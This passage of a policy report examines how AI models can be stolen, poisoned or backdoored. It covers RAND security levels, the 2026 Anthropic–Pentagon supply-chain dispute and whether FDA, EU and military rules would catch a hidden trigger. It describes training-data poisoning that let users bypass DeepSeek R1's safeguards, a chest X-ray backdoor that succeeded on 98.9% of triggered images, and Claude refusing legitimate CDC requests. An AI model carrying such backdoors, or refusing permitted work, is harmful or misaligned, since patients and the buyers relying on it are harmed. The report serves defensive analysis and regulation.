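A company at level 5 could fully protect its model from theft and still train it on poisoned web pages or sign a version with a backdoor. A scale for integrity would need further requirements, such as signed training data, build records for every version of the model and routine checks of the weights in memory. RAND's third level would be a sensible starting point because it introduces approval by several people and comparison with a known good state.

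### What level developers have reached

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". It also judged that standard products and practices could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom two. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

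The evidence since then is thin. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to the techniques behind advanced models. They write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures, and that companies can probably begin on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would disrupt normal work and might need government help, for instance to vet staff to official standards. This cautious judgement is based on research and consultation with experts, not on inspections of any company.

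Government security approvals are firmer evidence, but they cover only part of a developer's security. In June 2025, US authorities approved Anthropic's language model Claude for use under the government's "High" standard for cloud services. RAND lists compliance with that standard among its level 4 measures. The defence department's security agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Neither decision shows that the company meets the rest of level 4, and approval of a cloud service is little evidence of how secure the computers used to train the models are.

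The cases at ByteDance and xAI suggest that protection is lower in practice. At each of these large developers, one person apparently made a change that an enforced two-person rule should have stopped. The incidents happened in 2024 and 2025, and either company may have improved since. Suppliers of medical models are often much smaller and probably have fewer security staff, so a hospital should not assume that its supplier does better.

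Trusted execution environments have also lost some of their value. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed overwhelmingly that these environments were the right next step for protecting weights, and RAND requires them, when available, at level 4. But researchers published attacks on them in 2025 and 2026, so a company that relies on them to reach level 4 needs additional protection.

### How AI changes the cost of breaking in

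The expense of an intrusion depends on how many times an attacker can reuse the same tools. The average cost of one success is roughly

(F/n + c)/p

where F is the cost of finding a software flaw, n is the number of targets on which the attacker uses it, c is the cost of the work on each target, and p is the chance of success. RAND mentions $500,000 as the sort of estimate people give for a serious flaw in the Chrome browser. It adds that such figures overstate the cost to states, which use the same flaw many times.

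Suppose an attacker uses a $500,000 flaw on 100 targets, spends $20,000 on skilled work at each and succeeds at 5% of them. Each success costs an average of $500,000. If AI agents do the work for $1,000 per target, that average falls to $120,000. Apart from RAND's example, these figures are invented, but they show why cheaper labour matters even if AI does not make any single attempt more likely to succeed. If AI also makes it cheaper to find new flaws, the $500,000 cost of the flaw falls too.

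The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can break into a company on which many other organisations depend. It did not show how much a criminal or a state would save by using them. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to let many moderately skilled groups attempt attacks that once needed a state's resources. In that case, the measures in RAND's levels would still be useful, but stopping the attackers RAND assigned to level 2 might now take level 3 defences. RAND's estimates of what each group could do date from 2024 and give the chance that a single operation succeeds. An attack with a 2% chance of success each time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts.

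A single outsider can already poison the public data used to train a model, without breaking into any system. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. Banerjee and Aarne report that this allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards.

AI helps attackers with some tasks more than others. It can write convincing emails to steal passwords, but someone still has to recruit an employee or fit a device inside a locked building. Requiring two people to approve a change therefore remains valuable, provided that each uses a separate physical security key and a separate computer. If one administrator can reset both approvers' accounts, an intruder needs to compromise only that administrator. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, although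 hospitals often take months to install fixes on medical equipment.

### What a supplier can change after delivery

A buyer can protect its own systems well and still depend on the company that made the model. How much it relies on that company depends largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can change | How the buyer can limit this |
|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's servers | Weights, instructions and filters, at any time | Require notice of changes; test the service often |
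| On the buyer's machines, with automatic updates | Anything the next update contains | Hold each update until the buyer has tested and approved it |
| On the buyer's isolated network | Nothing, until the buyer installs a new version | Test each new version; keep the old one |

Isolating the network doesn't remove a backdoor that was in the model on delivery. The supplier could still activate it by getting the trigger into an image or document that the model processes. A buyer who keeps an old version also misses improvements and fixes.

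A state may pressure a supplier as well as break into its systems. RAND notes that security is much harder for companies whose own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. A foreign hospital or army that buys from such a company has to consider what that government could order the company to change.

### The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

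In a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, a court considered how far a supplier's influence over its model counts as a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

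On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

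The department first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its technology after deployment, meaning a way into the running system rather than behaviour hidden in the weights. It later dropped this argument and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. It then said that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", citing the company's public criticism and what it described as growing hostility in the press.

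The department also had a practical concern. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. A commander can't plan an operation that depends on a model that may refuse a task during it.

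Anthropic denied having any such control over a model in use. It told an appeals court that it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys a model, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The undisputed facts support much of this. Anthropic could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored the risk of users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not change the model's behaviour.

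Anthropic said its restrictions reflected the limits of the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. In its complaint, Anthropic called the government's actions unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

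Two federal courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The court noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and that the department kept negotiating with the company after calling it a risk. The law the court applied defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

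On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two votes to one. The law it applied covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but found that the department "reasonably feared" a future change to Claude's design that would stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

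Anthropic has the stronger argument about access, since the department dropped its claim. The department has a reasonable point about future versions, because the developer decides in training what a model will refuse. This can cause trouble even without malice. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this.

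Testing each version before installing it would catch most such refusals, but not one hidden behind a trigger. That danger exists with every supplier, including those that accept all lawful uses. A restriction that the supplier discloses and the buyer accepts does not breach integrity, because the buyer has authorised it. But the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" does not depend on secrecy, so it could arguably apply to any developer that trains its model to refuse some requests.

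## What regulators and military buyers require

The laws in the Anthropic dispute let a buyer exclude a supplier it distrusts. Most other rules on tampering apply earlier and set out what a supplier must show before selling a medical device or delivering a weapon. These rules differ in legal force. A company that breaks a law can lose the right to sell its product and may face penalties. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and a company can depart from that guidance if it satisfies the law in another way. Military requirements usually bind a supplier only through its contract.

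The most detailed rules concern medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them.

| Document | Status | What it covers on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the device law | Binding since March 2023 | Secure design, security updates and a list of software components |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, not binding | Signed updates, integrity checks, logs and security tests |
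| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft, not binding | Data poisoning, backdoors and deceptive inputs |
| FDA guidance on change plans, August 2025 | Final, not binding | Updates that need no new application |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | 15 types of threat to devices that use machine learning |
| Health sector council guidance, November 2025 | Voluntary | Secure design and incident response for AI devices |

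### Section 524B and who has to prove compliance

Section 524B applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, places the duties on the company that applies to sell the device. The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and must design and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It must release regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and fix critical ones as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials.

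None of these duties mentions AI, training data or weights. The maker of the X-ray model could list every software library it used and leave out the images used to train the model to recognise nodules. The law lets the FDA add requirements by regulation, so the agency could close this gap without a new act of Congress.

The FDA reads the definition broadly. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), treats a device with a USB port for servicing as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant to put it online. A portable X-ray machine with a built-in model would therefore normally qualify.

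A company that can't document its security may not get a full review. Won and Shapiro (2023), in *It's the Law Now*, report that the FDA was to add section 524B to its "refuse to accept" checklist from October 2023. Weak evidence can also lead the FDA to reject an application later. Makers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of software that relays patient alarms to a nursing station but lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. The agency would ask the maker for more data and, if these were inadequate, would probably refuse clearance.

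Failing to meet these duties is also a prohibited act under the device law (MedDeviceGuide, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) links them to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A maker that misstates its security to the FDA and then sells to government hospitals could be sued under the Act.

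### What the FDA recommends on integrity

The FDA's February 2026 guidance covers many of the steps between approving a model and running it. The FDA recommends that a device reject any update without a valid cryptographic signature or other proof of origin, and that makers sign the version number so that an intruder cannot reinstall an old release. The device should check its software, firmware and settings before running them, and makers should also verify the code while it runs. The FDA also advises storing security logs off the device and giving authorised staff a way to restore a trusted configuration.

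The FDA warns makers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, short checksums that detect accidental errors, because an attacker who alters a file can compute a matching checksum. The agency also accepts that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity", so following its advice would not stop a maker from signing a poisoned model.

One part of the FDA's guidance fits AI badly. When a maker applies for approval of a change, the FDA asks for full security documents if the change may affect cybersecurity, for example by adding a wireless connection. It asks for much less if an effect is unlikely, and one of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining the X-ray model on new images would seem to fit that description, because it changes only the weights. The maker would then have to supply only its vulnerability plan, the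 list of software components and a statement on critical vulnerabilities, none of which would normally reveal poisoned images. However, the FDA says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer could still ask about the training data.

### AI-specific guidance for medical devices

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance specifically on AI. It lists data poisoning among the risks and describes attackers who embed backdoors during training. To counter poisoning, the agency suggests that makers consider authenticating and cleaning their data, looking for anomalies, and using hashes.

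The draft calls for at least two kinds of security test. In fuzz testing, a program sends the device malformed inputs, such as a damaged image file, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the device. Both can find faults in the software around the model, but they may miss a model that has been altered to misread X-rays with a small mark in the corner, because those images are correctly formed and pass through the same code as any other X-ray.

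The FDA's advice on data may do more to protect integrity, although the agency wrote it mainly to make accuracy figures trustworthy. It advises makers to keep test data away from the development team and generally to take them from different hospitals than the training data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that experts label the data without seeing one another's decisions. Makers that start from an existing model are asked to state where they got it and what data it was trained on.

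Testing at separate hospitals would help to expose a natural backdoor, such as a reliance on one hospital's printed label, but not a planted one whose trigger does not appear at any of those hospitals.

The FDA's draft also describes plans for monitoring a device's accuracy after sale, but the agency generally doesn't require them for devices that enter the market by showing equivalence to an existing device.

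On 2 October 2026 the guidance was still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that had just begun. The head of its device centre had already announced a final version at a conference that spring, according to MedTech Dive (2026). But reviewers have not waited for it, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in questions about matters such as data poisoning, including for products that don't connect to the internet. This is the law firm's impression from its own clients, and it sells advice on such questions, but the account suggests that a maker who ignores the draft risks a delay.

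Makers can find more detailed guidance in CR515:2025 from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical technology. According to Hogan Lovells, CR515 covers 15 types of threat, including poisoned data or models, altered outputs and compromised machine-learning libraries. Under CR515, makers should link each threat to the harm a patient could suffer. AAMI (2026) announced in March that the FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised standards. Companies can therefore cite it more easily in applications, but they don't have to use it. AAMI issued CR515 as a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer.

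The Health Sector Coordinating Council, whose cybersecurity group represents more than 400 healthcare organisations, issued guidance in November 2025. According to Tamang, the guidance identifies model poisoning and corrupted data as threats that need their own defences and response plans. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 aims to give rural hospitals and other critical services better access to security tools, but Tamang notes that it does not mention data poisoning.

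US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the device rules, provided they can understand the basis for its advice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concludes that changes the FDA made in January 2026 will probably let more AI advice tools reach users without its review. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so the X-ray model remains a device. A hospital's prescribing assistant might be exempt, even though the experiments by Yang and colleagues showed how dangerous a poisoned one can be. Regulation of devices that generate text or images is at an even earlier stage. The FDA issued a discussion paper on them in August and asked for comments (FDA, 2026).

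### Approved change plans

Applying for approval of each update would be slow for a maker that improves its model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future updates in its original application so that the FDA can authorise them in advance (Ropes & Gray, 2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that updates covered by the plan need no new application, though other changes may still need one.

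The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of the X-ray model has approval to retrain it on images from two new scanners, provided the new version finds at least as many nodules on a fixed test set with no more false alarms. The table shows how different changes would fare.

| Change to the X-ray model | Does the plan cover it? | What the hospital would see |
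|---|---|---|
| Retraining for a listed scanner, with all tests passed | Yes | A signed update with a new version number |
| Retraining that finds fewer nodules | No | Nothing, because the maker may not release it under the plan |
| A new ability to detect fractures | No | Nothing until the FDA has authorised it |
| Weights altered by an intruder on the hospital's server | No | A file that fails its signature check |
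| Retraining on secretly poisoned images, with all tests passed | It appears to | A signed update with a new version number |

The plan sets out which updates the maker may release, but the hospital still needs a signature and a version number to recognise a permitted update. The final guidance of December 2024 added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals. A hospital could also ask the maker to state in the signed build record which part of the plan covers the update.

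The last row is the hardest case because the FDA authorises the method in advance and doesn't examine each new set of weights, so the maker's own tests are the only check before release. A plan could require the maker to screen every new batch of training images and stop the update if any group looks suspicious. That would cost little, and the FDA could judge the screening method before the first update.

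### Devices already in use

Section 524B applies when a company files an application, so a device that the FDA cleared before 29 March 2023 doesn't have to meet it merely because hospitals still use it. If the maker later changes the device enough to need a new application, the duties apply to that application. Congress also left intact the FDA's general powers over the safety of older devices.

Hospitals often keep equipment for ten years or more, and makers eventually stop updating it. The FDA recommends that makers tell customers in advance when support will end and have a process for handing over the risks, which it expects to grow with time. After support ends, the hospital has to protect a device it cannot repair. FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes hospitals that put older devices on separate parts of the network, watch their traffic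 for unexpected activity and delete patient data they no longer need. These measures can keep an intruder away from an old X-ray machine, but the machine still can't check a signature, so replacement is the only lasting solution for some devices.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training. The article also covers deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

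Under the EU AI Act, the developer must show that its system complies before selling it. If a medical AI system already needs an outside assessment under EU device law, an independent body examines the evidence. A developer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If a system continues to learn after sale, the developer does not need a new assessment for changes it specified at the first one.

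These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and 2027, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The 2024 text put medical devices in the product group. Until then, a hospital in the EU has to rely on the general safety and security requirements of device law. Systems put on the market before the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

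The phrase "where appropriate" lets a developer argue that a given defence doesn't suit its product, and the article sets no detection rate or test. Its general security duty concerns third parties, and a supplier that plants a backdoor in its own model is not one. Such a supplier would break other duties, such as those on accurate documentation, but an assessor would first have to discover the deception.

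### American and British military rules

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so armed forces set their own requirements. In the United States, the defence department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It binds the department's organisations, which pass the requirements on to suppliers in contracts.

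The directive requires designers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or loss of control. Hardware and software must have safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not choose new targets by itself. These rules require a safe state but let the designer decide how to achieve it.

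The department must also test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials review each weapon before development and again before use. A weapon that fails doesn't enter service. These rules apply less clearly to a targeting map such as Maven, because it proposes targets to people and doesn't fire weapons itself.

Congress dealt with AI security more directly in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the defence department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a policy on securing its AI systems against threats that include model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI that contractors develop or host for the department, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering by adversaries and insider threats. The framework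 is meant to be applied through procurement rules, so a company that supplies a target-recognition model has to comply once the requirements are in its contract. A requirement to deliver a signed record of training data is easier to enforce than a general demand for "protection against data poisoning", because an official can check whether the record was delivered.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its approach in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It applies across British defence and is based on the principle that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Like the American directive, it makes military organisations responsible for showing that a system is fit for use, but they depend on the supplier for much of the evidence.

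### Protein-design models and automated laboratories

Biotechnology has rules for records, pathogens and finished products, but they mostly don't cover the AI models used in design. In the United States, the FDA's regulation on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires companies to validate their computer systems and keep time-stamped audit trails so that they can detect altered records. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as those of clinical trials, formal safety studies and drug manufacturing. A laboratory that uses a model to propose new enzymes is usually working long before those stages, or on products the FDA doesn't regulate.

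Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the US government. Their security plans must limit access to certain computer systems and guard against malicious code. An automated laboratory that holds none of these pathogens or toxins doesn't have these duties, even if an attacker could use its robots to make something harmful. Smith and colleagues wanted to close this gap by classifying laboratories according to what they could produce.

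The EU's AI Act exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, so Article 15 does not cover an ordinary protein-design model, and no equivalent US rule does either. A company that alters or neglects its own model breaks none of these rules, and regulators examine the resulting protein only when it becomes a regulated product. This gives considerable protection for medicines, because a badly designed protein would have to get through years of trials, but industrial enzymes get far less scrutiny.

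### Would compliance have caught a hidden backdoor?

In Tamang's chest X-ray experiment, a model trained with 1% of its images poisoned correctly classified 86.9% of ordinary test images, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data. The backdoor succeeded on 98.9% of images containing the trigger. The table applies the rules to a model like this one, or to its nearest equivalent in each sector.

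| Sector and rule | Does it bind the supplier? | Would compliance catch the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| US health: section 524B | Yes | No |
| US health: draft AI guidance and CR515 | No | Only if the maker chose a suitable screen for its training data |
| EU health: Article 15 | From August 2028, for regulated products | Perhaps, depending on the evidence an assessor accepts |
| US defence: Directive 3000.09 | Through contracts | Only if a tester happened to use the trigger |
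| US defence: 2026 defence act | Through contracts | Perhaps, if the contract requires data records and screening |
| Biotechnology: design models | No specific rule | No |

Accuracy tests and penetration tests would not have caught Tamang's backdoor, nor would hashes taken after the images were poisoned. The poisoned model would even have passed a change plan that required no loss of accuracy.

Screening is the exception, since activation clustering found nearly all the poisoned images in this experiment. A maker that used this method to follow the FDA's suggestion to look for anomalies would almost certainly have discovered the attack. A maker that followed the same suggestion by searching for duplicate and damaged files would have found nothing. Neither the FDA's draft nor Article 15 sets a minimum standard that would distinguish between these methods.

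No test can prove that a finished model has no backdoor, so regulators have a good reason not to demand such proof. They could still require a named screening method, a signed history of the training data and a copy of the starting model for an independent examiner. Suppliers can produce all of these today, and inspectors can check that they have.

The existing rules are stronger after someone finds a backdoor than before. An American device maker must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and section 524B requires it to release a fix for a critical vulnerability as soon as possible. Fixing a backdoored model may mean retraining it on clean data, which could take weeks, and the hospital would have to switch the tool off in the meantime.
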